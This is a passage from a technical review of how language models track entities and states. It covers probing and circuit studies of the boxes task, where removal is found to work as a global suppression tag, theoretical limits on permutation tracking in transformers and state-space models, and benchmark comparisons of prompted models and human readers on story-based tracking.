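In one example, the apple starts in Box 0, the peach in Box 1, and the clock and the jar in Box 2. The other four boxes hold one object each. Three operations then put a watch into Box 1, remove the jar from Box 2 and move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1. The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model should name the peach, the watch and the apple.

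If the model keeps a running record, its activations at this point should show where every object is, including the clock in Box 2. If it gathers only the information it needs to answer the question, its activations should show what is in Box 1 and little about the other boxes.

Tang and colleagues trained probes on the activations at the last word, "the". For each of the 100 objects in the dataset, a whole-world probe predicted which box the object was in, if any. A queried-box probe predicted only whether the object was in the queried box. Most of the 100 objects never appear in a given problem and are easy to predict correctly, so the researchers also calculated a "non-trivial" accuracy that counts only the objects mentioned in the text.

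In Code Llama, the non-trivial accuracy of the whole-world probes stayed below 30% at every layer, compared with about 12% for guessing. The queried-box probes reached nearly 90%, compared with 50% for guessing. Other probes detected very accurately whether the text had mentioned an object. The activations therefore contain some information about the other objects, but it isn't organized by box.

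The low figure is about what we would expect if the model had worked out only the contents of the queried box. If we ignore removed objects, about one object in seven is in that box. A probe that placed those objects correctly and chose at random among the other six boxes for the rest would score about 2/7, or 29%.

The high figure is less impressive than it looks. Because an object can be in only one of the seven boxes, a queried-box probe that always answered "no" would score about 86% if the questions covered the boxes evenly. Tang and colleagues therefore also measured how many of a box's objects the probes found, and how often the probes were right when they reported that an object was in the box. They did this at three places in the text:

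| Where the probe reads Code Llama's activations | Non-trivial accuracy | Present objects found | "Present" reports that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box number in an operation | 88 | 29 | 13 |
| Box number in the question | 77 | 36 | 9 |
| Last word before the answer | 89 | 63 | 57 |

(Percentages. At an operation, the probe has to report the contents of the box up to that point.)

The first and last rows have almost the same accuracy but differ greatly in the other two columns. Before the question, a probe could recover little about a box's contents, even from the sentence that had just changed them. Probes recovered much more at the last word, though they still missed over a third of the objects. This supports the idea that the model gathers information late.

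### When a probe finds nothing

A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that low accuracy can mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is too simple to extract it.

A probe can miss information that a model represents if the probe's labels don't match the form of the representation. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found an example of this in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They studied a small transformer trained on the moves of Othello, a board game in which black and white discs change color. A simple probe that labeled each square as black, white or empty was right only about 75% of the time. When they changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player whose turn it was,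 the same kind of probe was right over 99% of the time in the later layers.

Tang and colleagues used simple probes too, so they could have missed a record of the boxes in some unexpected form. A different kind of experiment makes this less likely. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) altered the activations of four Gemma and Llama models to see how the answers changed. In one of their problems, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The text then swaps the contents of R and S and asks about one of the boxes.

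Oh and Demberg ran a model on two versions of a problem and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying the activations from the end of the swap sentence mainly affected the answer about one box, whereas it should have changed the answers about all the boxes if the model had finished updating its record by then. Copying the activations from just before the answer had a stronger effect for every box. The model evidently takes in some information about the swap as it reads, but works out the new contents mainly when it answers. Their main experiments involved only one swap, so the model could handle longer sequences differently.

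### Looking for one update per layer

A model that works out a box's contents only after reaching the question could still apply the operations in order, using one layer after another. In the example above, Box 1 contains the peach, then the peach and the watch, then the peach, the watch and the apple. If the model went through these states in turn, a probe should find the first in early layers, the second in later layers and the third in still later layers.

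Tang and colleagues trained probes to read each past state of the queried box. The probes read past states less accurately than the final state, and in roughly the same layers rather than earlier ones. This is what one would expect if the model combined all the relevant sentences at once. Even then, a probe could partly read past states because they share objects with the final one. Llama 3.1 showed the same pattern.

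By contrast, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that models trained on permutations do combine changes through successive layers, as the next section describes. Tang and colleagues suspect that models have less need to do this in the boxes task, because every operation names the objects it affects. If they are right, their finding may not hold for Kim and Schuster's harder version, where an instruction moves the contents of a box without naming them.

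Gathering information late also suits the design of a transformer. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) explains that a transformer keeps all the earlier text available, so it can wait to select the relevant parts until it needs them. A running record is harder to maintain because each new state depends on the one before. The model has to compute each state in a deeper layer than the last, and it eventually runs out of layers.

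### Binding an object to a box

To say what a box contains, a model needs a way to link objects to boxes, which researchers call binding. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) traced how Llama 7B does this in a version of the boxes task with no operations. Each problem lists seven objects and their boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F", and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the".

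The attention mechanism in each layer consists of many heads, which work in parallel and bring in different information from earlier words. To find the heads that mattered, Prakash and colleagues replaced a head's output with its output on a different problem and measured how much less likely the right answer became. They started with the heads that affect the answer directly, then looked for the heads that affect those, and so on. This gave them a circuit, a set of connected parts that carries out a task. It has 72 heads and works in four steps:

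1. At the first mention of Box F, some heads collect information about the phrase it appears in.
2. At the mention of Box F in the question, other heads look back to the first mention and pick up the position of its object in the list.
3. At the last word, a further group of heads receives this position.
4. Also at the last word, but usually in later layers, heads use the position to find the object and copy its name, "apple".

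When the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, the circuit alone scored 66%, the same as the full model. Random sets of equally many heads scored zero. In three fine-tuned versions of the model, the same circuit recovered at least 88% of each version's full accuracy.

The heads in the middle of the circuit pass on the object's position rather than its name. In one test, the document was in Box X, the pot in Box Y and the cross in Box Z, and the question was about Box X. The researchers replaced these heads' output with their output from another problem, where the answer was "computer", the third object in that problem's list. The model then tended to answer "cross", the third object in the original problem. If the heads had passed on the name, it would have answered "computer".

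The question comes at the end, so a model has to process the text before it without knowing what will be asked. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, suggest that this is why models store information with a kind of address and retrieve it only when a question requires it. In larger Llama models that had to work out what characters in a story believed, the researchers found the address of the answer at the last word in the middle layers and the answer itself only in later layers.

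In longer lists, models rely on more than position. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested models in *Mixing Mechanisms* on lists of 20 groups of linked words, such as people and the foods they love. Position dominated near the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behavior in the middle. There the models relied more on the word in the question, or on a direct pointer to the answer. The boxes task has a much shorter list, with seven boxes, but the four steps above are probably still a simplification.

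### How "put" works

Tang and colleagues used the same method to study what happens when an operation adds an object to a box. Each of their problems asked about a box that held one object from the initial description and another that an operation had added. They traced a separate circuit for each object.

The two circuits shared many of the heads that fetch the object, but few of the heads that bind it to its box. The two sets of binding heads still seemed to perform the same function. When the researchers replaced a group of heads in one circuit with the matching group from the other, the binding heads were the most interchangeable.

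Both circuits also pass on the positions of objects. In one problem, the apple starts in Box 1 and the jade in Box 2, then the map goes into Box 3 and the photo into Box 1. The right answer for Box 1 is the apple and the photo. The researchers copied activations into this problem from another one, where the answer was the second object in the description and the first object added by an operation. Code Llama then tended to predict the jade and the map, which have those positions in the original problem.

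A "put" sentence therefore works much like an extra line in the initial description. The model can fetch each object that the text has bound to Box 1, so it doesn't need to update the box's contents. But it often fails to fetch all of the objects. On problems with a single "put", Code Llama usually listed only the objects from the description or only the ones added later, and it got the full list right 19% of the time.

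### How "remove" works

A model can't handle removal by fetching, because it has to leave out an object that the text put in the box. Copying activations is also less useful here, because it better reveals what makes a model name an object than what stops it. Tang and colleagues instead looked at the scores a model gives to possible next words before it chooses one. They compared each object's score in a text with a removal to its score in the same text without the removal.

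In one pair of texts, Box 0 contains the apple and the cake, an operation removes the apple, and the question is about Box 0. In another pair, the apple and the cake are in Box 1, the operation removes the apple from that box, and the question is still about Box 0. This second removal is irrelevant to the question, so the model should treat the apple like any other object outside Box 0.

Adding a removal such as "Remove the apple from Box 1" raised the scores of most objects in the text, perhaps because it made clearer that the next word should be an object. But it raised the apple's score by less, so the apple fell in the ranking. This effect was strongest when the removal concerned the box being asked about, but it also appeared when the removal concerned another box, so a removal works partly like an instruction not to mention the object at all. The researchers found the same tendency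 in most of the other models they tried, including two not trained on code.

They then looked for the source of this effect within the removal sentence. Probes could detect that an object had been removed from a particular box from the activations at either the object's name or the box number. The researchers call this information a "remove tag". To find out which copy of the tag the model uses, they erased the information the probe relied on, at one place and in one layer at a time, and let the model answer.

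Erasing the tag at the object's name in an early layer brought the object back into the answer, while the model still listed the other objects in the box. Erasing the tag at the box number did not bring the object back, and neither did stronger changes there, even though the probes had been more accurate at that position. The results were similar in Llama 3.1. A probe can therefore find information that the model doesn't use, which is the opposite of the problem with the Othello probes.

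The tag's location helps explain why removal applies everywhere. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", "jar" comes before "Box 2", and a transformer's activations at a word can reflect only the text up to that word. The tag on "jar" therefore can't reflect which box this sentence names, though it may reflect where the jar was before. By contrast, when the researchers erased the information that an operation had put an object into a box, the erasure worked best at the box number.

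The problem doesn't show up in the original dataset because each object exists only once, can be removed only from the box it is in, and never comes back. Once the jar has been removed from Box 2, it isn't in any box, so a model that suppresses the jar in every box gives the right answer. Global removal is therefore a shortcut in the same sense as counting rules in SimpleLogic.

### Three tests that the dataset lacks

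If removal is global, a model should fail when an object stays in one box, or returns to one, despite a removal elsewhere. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 problems for each of three such situations. The table shows how often each model wrongly left out the object.

| Situation | Example | Correct answer includes | Code Llama | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an object from a box it is not in | The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | the hat | 84 | 49 |
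| The same kind of object in two boxes | Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | the pill | 56 | 27 |
| Putting a removed object back | Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | the peach | 62 | 1 |

(Percentages. The examples are shortened and reworded.)

Both models failed most often when the hat was not in the box the instruction named, but this is also the least fair test. The instruction can't be followed as written, so a person might assume that the writer had confused the box numbers and meant Box 3. Some of the models' errors could come from interpreting the instruction the same way.

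The problems with two pills are better evidence, because the instruction makes sense and clearly does not affect the pill in Box 3. Code Llama still left that pill out more than half the time, and Llama 3.1 more than a quarter of the time.

A model might also leave out an object for reasons unrelated to the tag, especially Code Llama, which often gives incomplete lists. To check whether the tag was responsible, the researchers took the problems where a model had failed and erased the tag at the object's name in the removal sentence. The table shows how often this brought the object back at the layer where erasing worked best.

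| Situation | Code Llama | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Removing an object from a box it is not in | 66 | 59 |
| The same kind of object in two boxes | 73 | 74 |
| Putting a removed object back | 24 | 50 |

(Percentages of the failed problems.)

The tag therefore seems to have caused most of the failures in the first two situations. For Code Llama, erasing it would cut the failure rate with the misplaced hat from 84% to about 29%. Tang and colleagues present this only as a proof of concept. It is not yet a practical repair, because someone has to know in advance that the removal shouldn't affect the answer. Erasing the tag after a genuine removal would bring back an object that should be gone.

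Erasing the tag helped Code Llama much less when an operation had put the object back. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model also has to take account of the order of the operations, which erasing a tag can't fix. A simpler explanation may be that Code Llama rarely lists both an object from the description and one that an operation added, even when nothing has been removed. The correct answer in their example contains both the apple, which was in Box 0 from the start, and the peach, which was added. On problems like this one, Code Llama named 61% of the objects it should have, compared with 66% on ordinary problems with a single "put". Much of its 62% failure rate may therefore have little to do with removal.

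Llama 3.1 failed in this situation only 1% of the time, or on about three problems, so the 50% success rate for erasing the tag means very little. Its errors with the hat and the pills show that it still removes objects globally to some extent, but a later "put" apparently outweighs the tag. Tang and colleagues found that moving an object leaves a remove tag on its name and also binds it to the new box, so the binding must likewise outweigh the tag whenever a model correctly names the object there.

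How the tag lowers an object's score is still unknown. Tang and colleagues tested whether the tag works through positions, as binding does, by copying the activations of a whole removal sentence from one problem to another. At best, this shifted the removal to the object in the matching position only about 15% of the time.

### What written reasoning might change

All of these results come from models that answered without writing anything first. Those models are now much less capable than the best ones, and outside researchers can't examine the activations of the leading closed models in this way. Llama 3.1's success at putting objects back also shows that a failure in one model need not appear in a larger one.

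Written reasoning helps with entity tracking, and Tang and colleagues suggest this may be because it splits a long problem into short ones, where the tag at the box number is still clear. That tag could in principle support correct removal, but it becomes harder to read as operations accumulate. However, their own results cast some doubt on this explanation. When they erased tags in problems with only one operation, where the tag at the box number should be clearest, the models still relied on the tag at the object's name.

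Written steps also become part of the input, so a model that lists the contents of every box after each operation can start the next update from its latest list and ignore everything earlier. It would still have to apply each removal once. If it removed the pill from both boxes, the mistake would carry over to every later list.

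## Tracking permutations: what transformers can compute

Operations in the basic boxes task name the objects they move, so a model can look up the sentences it needs once it has read the question. In permutation tracking, the text says only which places exchange their contents, and the model has to work out where each object ends up. A permutation is a reordering of a fixed set of objects. Mathematicians know a great deal about how permutations combine, and researchers have used this knowledge to prove limits on what models can compute and to recognize the methods that trained models use.

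### Four swaps of five objects

Suppose that five boxes each contain one object and that four instructions each swap the contents of two boxes.

| Instruction | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 | Box 4 | Box 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | apple | bell | cup | drum | egg |
| Swap Boxes 1 and 3 | cup | bell | apple | drum | egg |
| Swap Boxes 3 and 5 | cup | bell | egg | drum | apple |
| Swap Boxes 2 and 3 | cup | egg | bell | drum | apple |
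| Swap Boxes 1 and 5 | apple | egg | bell | drum | cup |

As in the boxes task, the swaps must stay in order, but we can group them in any way, a property mathematicians call associativity. Together, the first two swaps move the contents of Box 1 to Box 5, those of Box 5 to Box 3 and those of Box 3 to Box 1. The last two exchange the contents of Boxes 2 and 3, and those of Boxes 1 and 5. The first pair takes the egg from Box 5 to Box 3, and the second takes it on to Box 2, which agrees with the table. We can work out the effect of the second pair without knowing what is in any box, so two people could work on the two pairs at the same time. Combining results in pairs takes two rounds for four swaps, three for eight and ten for 1,000.

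In the general version of the task, each instruction can be any of the 120 reorderings of five objects, all of which can be built from swaps. The task isolates the effect of ordered updates, but it leaves out much of what tracking involves in ordinary text. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) gives the example of a story in which a book ends up with Mary, which makes words about reading more likely later on. It recommends more realistic tracking tasks as targets for new model designs.

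### Circuits of fixed and growing depth

The pairing method needs one more round each time the number of swaps doubles. If each round takes a layer, a transformer will run out of layers on a long enough sequence. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) explains why there is probably no method that keeps the number of rounds fixed as the sequence grows.

Their argument is about circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each compute a yes-or-no value from earlier values. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path, so it measures how many steps have to happen one after another. Two classes of problem matter here:

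- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input is. A gate can read any number of values and check, for example, whether most of them are true.
- NC¹ contains the problems that circuits can solve if each gate reads at most two values and the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Doubling the input then adds only a fixed amount of depth.

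In both classes, the number of gates can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Most theorists believe NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, assuming that the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. The limit comes from processing all positions in parallel, which also makes transformers fast to train. Tracking five objects is in NC¹, because the pairing method solves it. In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that it is also as hard as any problem in NC¹, because a very shallow circuit can translate any such problem into a sequence of permutations of five objects. So if a transformer with a fixed number of layers could track five objects through sequences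 of every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class.

This argument requires at least five objects. With three, it is enough to track whether the number of swaps is even or odd, along with a second count that cycles through 0, 1 and 2. Fixed-depth circuits can do this kind of counting.

The wording of a problem can also change how hard it is. Merrill and colleagues note that following a story in which five people trade coins is among the hardest problems in NC¹, while the boxes task in Kim and Schuster's format is not. Following a chess game is also among the hardest if the record gives only the starting and ending square of each move. They found a series of 12 moves that swaps two pieces and leaves the rest of the board unchanged, so a long game can encode any series of swaps.

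The limit applies to sequences of unlimited length, so we can't use it to predict when a particular model will fail. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proved that a transformer can track states if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. According to *T^2MLR* (2026), the shallowest known method that transformers can learn needs log₂ *N* layers, rounded up, for *N* permutations, which is seven layers for 100 permutations and ten for 1,000. A model with 64 layers has enough for any text it could read. If it loses track after a handful of swaps, the cause is probably what it has learned rather than a lack of layers.

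### Why state-space models share the limit

Older recurrent networks update a running state after every word, which suits permutation tracking, but they are slow to train because each update has to wait for the previous one. State-space models such as S4 and Mamba seem to combine a running state with fast training. Each layer updates its state by the rule

*h*ᵢ = *A*ᵢ*h*ᵢ₋₁ + *B*ᵢ*x*ᵢ,

where *x*ᵢ is the current input, *h*ᵢ is the new state and *A*ᵢ determines what happens to the old one.

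Merrill and colleagues proved that S4 and Mamba are also limited to problems in TC⁰. In S4, *A* is the same at every step, while in Mamba it changes but only scales each number in the state separately. In both cases, a circuit of fixed depth can compute the combined effect of any number of steps. Scaling by 2 and then 3 has the same effect as scaling by 3 and then 2, whereas the result of a series of swaps depends on their order.

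Applying a nonlinear function to the state at every step removes the limit and turns the model into an ordinary recurrent network. Letting each input select a full matrix *A*, which can move numbers from one place in the state to another, also removes it, and much of the training can still run in parallel.

To test the theory, Merrill and colleagues trained models on three tasks with 60 possible states each and recorded how many layers a model needed to reach 90% accuracy. A recurrent network and a state-space model with the second change needed one layer at every sequence length tested. On a five-object permutation task, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer, as the theory predicts. But they also needed more layers on a mixture of four-object permutations and counting, which circuits of fixed depth can solve. A model can therefore fail to learn a method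 even when no known limit rules it out.

Newer designs use similar changes. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) turned permutation tracking into Python sessions that occasionally print a variable's value. Recurrent models with suitable update rules did very well, but transformers failed. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports similar results on StateBench, a test in which a text assigns values to variables and swaps them. After training on up to 256 updates, one version of Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design, handled sequences about ten times as long, while transformers did not fully learn the swaps even at the training lengths.

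### Two methods that transformers learn

Transformers can learn to track permutations over shorter sequences. Li, Guo and Andreas trained them to do so without written reasoning, then examined how they did it. Most experiments used Pythia-160M, a small pretrained transformer with 12 layers. The researchers generated a million sequences of 100 permutations, for both three and five objects, and fine-tuned the models to give the order of the objects after each permutation.

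A 12-layer model can't apply 100 permutations one layer at a time, and the models instead learned one of two faster methods. The first is the associative scan, the pairing method applied at every position at once. After one layer, each position holds the combined effect of its own permutation and the one before it. After two layers it covers the last four permutations, and after three the last eight, so seven layers are enough for all 100. Until the permutations a position covers reach back to the start of the text, its activations encode how those permutations rearrange the objects, not where the objects are.

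The second method begins with parity, meaning whether an order takes an even or an odd number of swaps to produce. The final order in the table above took four swaps, so its parity is even, and no odd number of swaps could produce it. To find the parity, a model only has to check whether the number of odd permutations in the text is even or odd, which takes a few layers however long the text is. Knowing the parity rules out 60 of the 120 possible orders of five objects. The model then uses a scan to choose among the rest.

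To tell the methods apart, Li, Guo and Andreas ran a model on two sequences that differed only in the first permutation. During the second run, they restored activations from the first run for a stretch at the beginning of the text, one layer at a time, and checked whether the answer changed back. The stretch they needed to restore roughly doubled with each layer, as expected if the model used a scan. It would have grown by one position per layer if the model had applied one permutation per layer. In models that used parity first, restoring the middle layers often only partly restored the answer, which kept the parity of the altered sequence because earlier layers had already passed that parity to the end of the text.

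Other evidence fits the same division:

| Evidence | Associative scan | Parity first |
|---|---|---|
| Where a probe can read the parity | In the last layer or nowhere | From early layers on |
| Attention heads that favor odd permutations | None | At least two, in early layers |
| Progress in training | Parity and full order improve together | Parity comes first |
| Longer sequences | Parity and full order fail at the same length | Full order fails sooner than parity |

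In the three-object task, for example, a probe on the early layers of a parity-first model gave the correct order a probability of about one-third. Each parity includes three of the six possible orders, so this is the probability one would expect if the model had computed only the parity by that point.

Li, Guo and Andreas caution that these patterns are necessary but not sufficient signs of each method, and that the models' full procedures are probably more complicated. They found no sign of step-by-step tracking or of the fixed-depth counting method that would work for three objects.

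Models that used the scan generally handled longer sequences better. In one experiment, five GPT-2 models were trained on progressively longer sequences. All five tracked the first 25 permutations perfectly. The two that used the scan also handled 50, but the three that used parity first did not. Parity is easy to extend to longer sequences, so the weak point of the parity-first models is probably their second stage.

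Which method a model learned depended mainly on its design and starting parameters, though sometimes the order of the training data alone decided it. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the scan, while those trained from scratch tended to learn the parity-first method. The researchers could also steer models toward the parity-first method by first training them to predict only the parity.

### Parallel methods and shortcuts

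An associative scan doesn't go through the swaps one at a time, but it isn't a shortcut in the sense used so far, because a correct scan gives the right answer for every sequence that its layers can cover. Similarly, the hand-built BERT for SimpleLogic applies many rules at once and makes no mistakes within its depth limit. The removal method in the boxes task also works in parallel, but it gives wrong answers about a second pill even in a very short text.

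*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) uses "shortcut" for any method that needs far fewer layers than there are steps, including exact ones. The paper proves that a transformer can exactly track any system with a fixed number of states if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the sequence's length. For many such systems, including permutations of up to four objects, a fixed number of layers is enough.

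An exact method can still become a shortcut in the other sense if a model learns only part of it. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to determine whether a string of zeros and ones contained an even or odd number of ones. A transformer can count the ones in parallel and then map the total to even or odd, but it has to learn that mapping separately for each total. The models were accurate on strings like those in training, where about half the digits were ones. They did worse when the proportion changed, because this produced totals that had been rare in training. They also did much worse on longer strings, while a recurrent network remained perfectly accurate in both tests.

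The scans that Li, Guo and Andreas found were incomplete in a similar way. With one round per layer, 12 layers could cover 4,096 permutations, but the models' accuracy dropped sharply on sequences not much longer than the training length of 100.

### Writing down the intermediate states

Written reasoning gets around the limit on layers because each new step can start from a state the model has already written down. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five objects through a sequence of any length if the number of written steps grows in proportion to that length. Under the same assumption about TC⁰ and NC¹, it cannot do so if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the length. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that a transformer with no limit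 on written steps can compute anything a computer can.

Written steps also give a model more information during training, which alone could explain an improvement. To test this, Li, Liu and colleagues trained a second group of models to produce the same intermediate results without reading their earlier results back. On five-object permutations, this group mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. Only the models that could reuse what they had written did well, so the extra training information was not enough. Li, Liu and colleagues' theory also explains an earlier finding that replacing written reasoning with a row of dots doesn't improve accuracy, because the dots take up as much space as reasoning but don't record a state.

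Liu and colleagues had already trained transformers with up to 16 layers to over 99% accuracy on sequences of 100 permutations without written steps, so the low score doesn't mean that transformers can't learn the task this way. Their result was the best of 20 training runs, and training was unstable.

### Three small tasks for prompted models

Proofs about what a transformer could compute do not show what a model has learned from ordinary text. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) uses three simple tasks to test what models have learned. In LinearWorld, three people stand in a line and swap positions, and the model must say whether one is to the left or right of another. In HandSwap, three people swap what they are holding (an apple, a banana or nothing). In Lights, five switches turn the lights in three rooms on or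 off.

Each prompt included one worked example and up to ten updates. Rezaee and colleagues ran every model with and without an instruction to write out its reasoning. The table gives the average accuracy after six to ten updates, calculated from their results for each number of updates.

| Model | LinearWorld, without and with | HandSwap, without and with | Lights, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
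| GPT-3.5 | 50, 46 | 34, 35 | 45, 58 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 46, 45 | 32, 33 | 39, 76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 49, 53 | 39, 34 | 62, 60 |
| Llama 3 70B | 55, 80 | 30, 74 | 74, 98 |
| GPT-4o | 100, 99 | 98, 100 | 100, 100 |
| Ignoring all updates | 48 | 32 | 49 |

(Percentages correct.)

Nearly all the models were close to perfect with no updates, so they understood the questions. Llama 3 70B gained the most from the instruction to reason. Without that instruction, its accuracy on HandSwap fell to about chance after only three swaps. Theoretical limits on transformers can't explain this, because a fixed number of layers is enough to track three objects, and three swaps can be combined in just two rounds of pairing.

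GPT-4o often wrote out steps even without being instructed to, so its results don't show that it could track states without them. The correlation between the length of its answers and the number of updates was 0.85 without the instruction and 0.91 with it. For Llama 3 70B, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.79.

Mixtral's accuracy nearly doubled on Lights but did not improve on the swaps. One reason may be that Lights is an easier kind of problem. Each press turns a light on or off regardless of its earlier state, so the last press that affects a room determines the answer. The worked examples may also have affected the results. The example for Lights goes through the presses one by one, whereas the examples for the two swap tasks give only the final positions or objects. A model that copied the swap examples would not write down the intermediate states it needed.

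In a variant of LinearWorld, people moved a given number of units left or right instead of swapping places. The models did better on this version, even though it required arithmetic. They often added up one person's moves, as in 5 + 3 − 2 = 6, without tracking anyone else. This doesn't work for swaps, where a person's position depends on what the others did.

### Hundreds of swaps

In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) gave newer models documents in which five people swap rooms 1,000 times. The models had to reason without running code, and an answer counted as correct only if all five rooms were right.

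| Model | Documents solved, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 each |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, Gemini 4 Carbon | 4 each |
| Grok 4.7 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.5-397B, Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 each |

By chance, one of the five documents ended with everyone back in their original room, so answering that nobody had moved would score 1. Qwen3.5-397B answered with the starting rooms, much as Flan-T5 repeated the starting contents in the boxes task. Nemotron-3-Ultra always ran out of output tokens before it answered. Sonnet used a median of 27,661 reasoning tokens per document, or about 28 per swap.

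Written steps were just as important on very short problems. In another of Lee's tests, Qwen3.8-27B had to combine two permutations of five items. Without visible reasoning, it usually repeated the second permutation as its answer and got 3 of 100 problems right. It got 96 of 100 right when it wrote out intermediate steps.

Lee also had the models list the swaps and used a short program to apply them in order. All seven models tested this way at every length solved every document, including four that had failed or mostly failed at 1,000 swaps on their own. Those four could evidently read each swap correctly but had difficulty combining them.

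StateBench has even longer problems, with up to 64,000 updates, and divides them into four levels. At the first level, a variable's value never changes. At the second, the text can replace the value with a new one. At the third, the new value can depend on the old one, as in *x* = *x* + 5. At the fourth, variables can swap values. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did well on the first two levels. On the other two, they fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

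Some of these failures may come from limits on output. When Lee ran StateBench problems of about 32,000 tokens with a limit of 16,384 output tokens, Opus 5.5 correctly answered all 17 third-level problems it finished and ran out of tokens on the other 13. GPT-6 Sol's failures are harder to explain this way. It finished 26 of 30 fourth-level problems and got none right. Quadrupling the limit and raising its reasoning effort brought its score to only 1 out of 30. When it could write and run a program, it solved 27.

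## Entity tracking in stories and images

The boxes task and the permutation tasks describe every change in a short, regular command. People more often learn where things are by following a story or watching someone move them. Several recent tests keep the changes simple but present them as stories, pictures or videos, which can sharply raise or lower scores.

### Stories about tidying a room

Drożdż and Heilbron generated their stories from fixed templates, but they read like ordinary prose. In one story, Sophia puts a key into a blue basket, where she notices a photo. She moves the key to a box and the photo to a bag, then glances out of the window. The question is where one object, such as the key, ended up.

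The stories have five levels of complexity. At the first, one object goes into one container and stays there. At the second, it moves once to another container. The third level has two objects and three containers, the fourth has three of each, and the fifth has four of each.

There are two kinds of question. An open question asks for the missing word in "The key is in the ...". A forced-choice question offers two continuations of the story. In one, Sophia later takes the key out of the box, where it really is, and in the other she takes it out of another container. People picked one of the continuations, and for language models the researchers compared the probabilities of the two, as in BabyLM's version of the boxes task.

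### People with 40 seconds to read

The 48 human participants, all native English speakers, had 40 seconds to read each story, then 15 seconds to read the question and answer it. They saw only the first four levels, because a pilot study had shown that the fourth was already demanding. Drożdż and Heilbron excluded anyone who scored below 50% on a task, leaving 41 people for the open questions and 43 for the forced-choice ones.

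Accuracy on open questions fell from 87.2% at the first level to 65.0% at the fourth, and on forced-choice questions from 89.0% to 76.0%. Each additional level reduced the odds of a right answer by about a third.

These figures probably understate what people can do. About one answer in eight was wrong even when the story put a single object into a single container, which looks more like lapses of attention than trouble with tracking. Kim and Schuster reported no trouble with the much longer boxes problems when they could reread the text. Drożdż and Heilbron set the time limits to measure what people take in as they read, without notes or step-by-step working. The human average therefore comes from hurried readers who, unlike the models, were apparently working from memory.

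Drożdż and Heilbron conclude that a story's complexity lowers human accuracy but its length does not. When they asked about objects from different points in the same kind of story, an object's position made no significant difference. This is evidence against the idea that people simply forget the earlier events, but it doesn't fully rule out an effect of length, because the more complex stories were also longer.

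### Accuracy by model size

On forced-choice questions, where guessing scores 50%, the Pythia models' accuracy rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. Drożdż and Heilbron found human-level accuracy in models with 410 million parameters or more. The models' averages include the fifth level and give more weight to the harder stories than the human averages do, so in this respect the comparison disadvantages the models.

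A second family, OLMo 2, did better at similar sizes. Like people, these models lost accuracy as the stories became more complex, by 18 points for the 1-billion-parameter version and 7 points for the 13-billion-parameter version. The 32-billion-parameter version did worse than the 13-billion-parameter one, perhaps because its developers had changed the training procedure. Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) stayed near 100% at every level of complexity. Both date from 2024, so the stories are too easy to tell current models apart.

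Drożdż and Heilbron also compared the OLMo 2 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning raised accuracy on open questions by up to 52.4 points. It did not help on forced-choice questions, where the smallest model's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. The researchers infer that the base models could already track objects and that instruction tuning taught them to express this ability in their answers.

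That may be right, but small models look much weaker on open questions than on forced-choice ones. Even after instruction tuning, OLMo 2 scored 55.3% on open questions at 1 billion parameters and 65.6% at 13 billion, compared with 75.3% for people on the first four levels. Only the 32-billion version, at 93.5%, clearly did better than people. Only the forced-choice results therefore support the claim of human-level tracking at 410 million parameters.

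### Volcanoes in baskets

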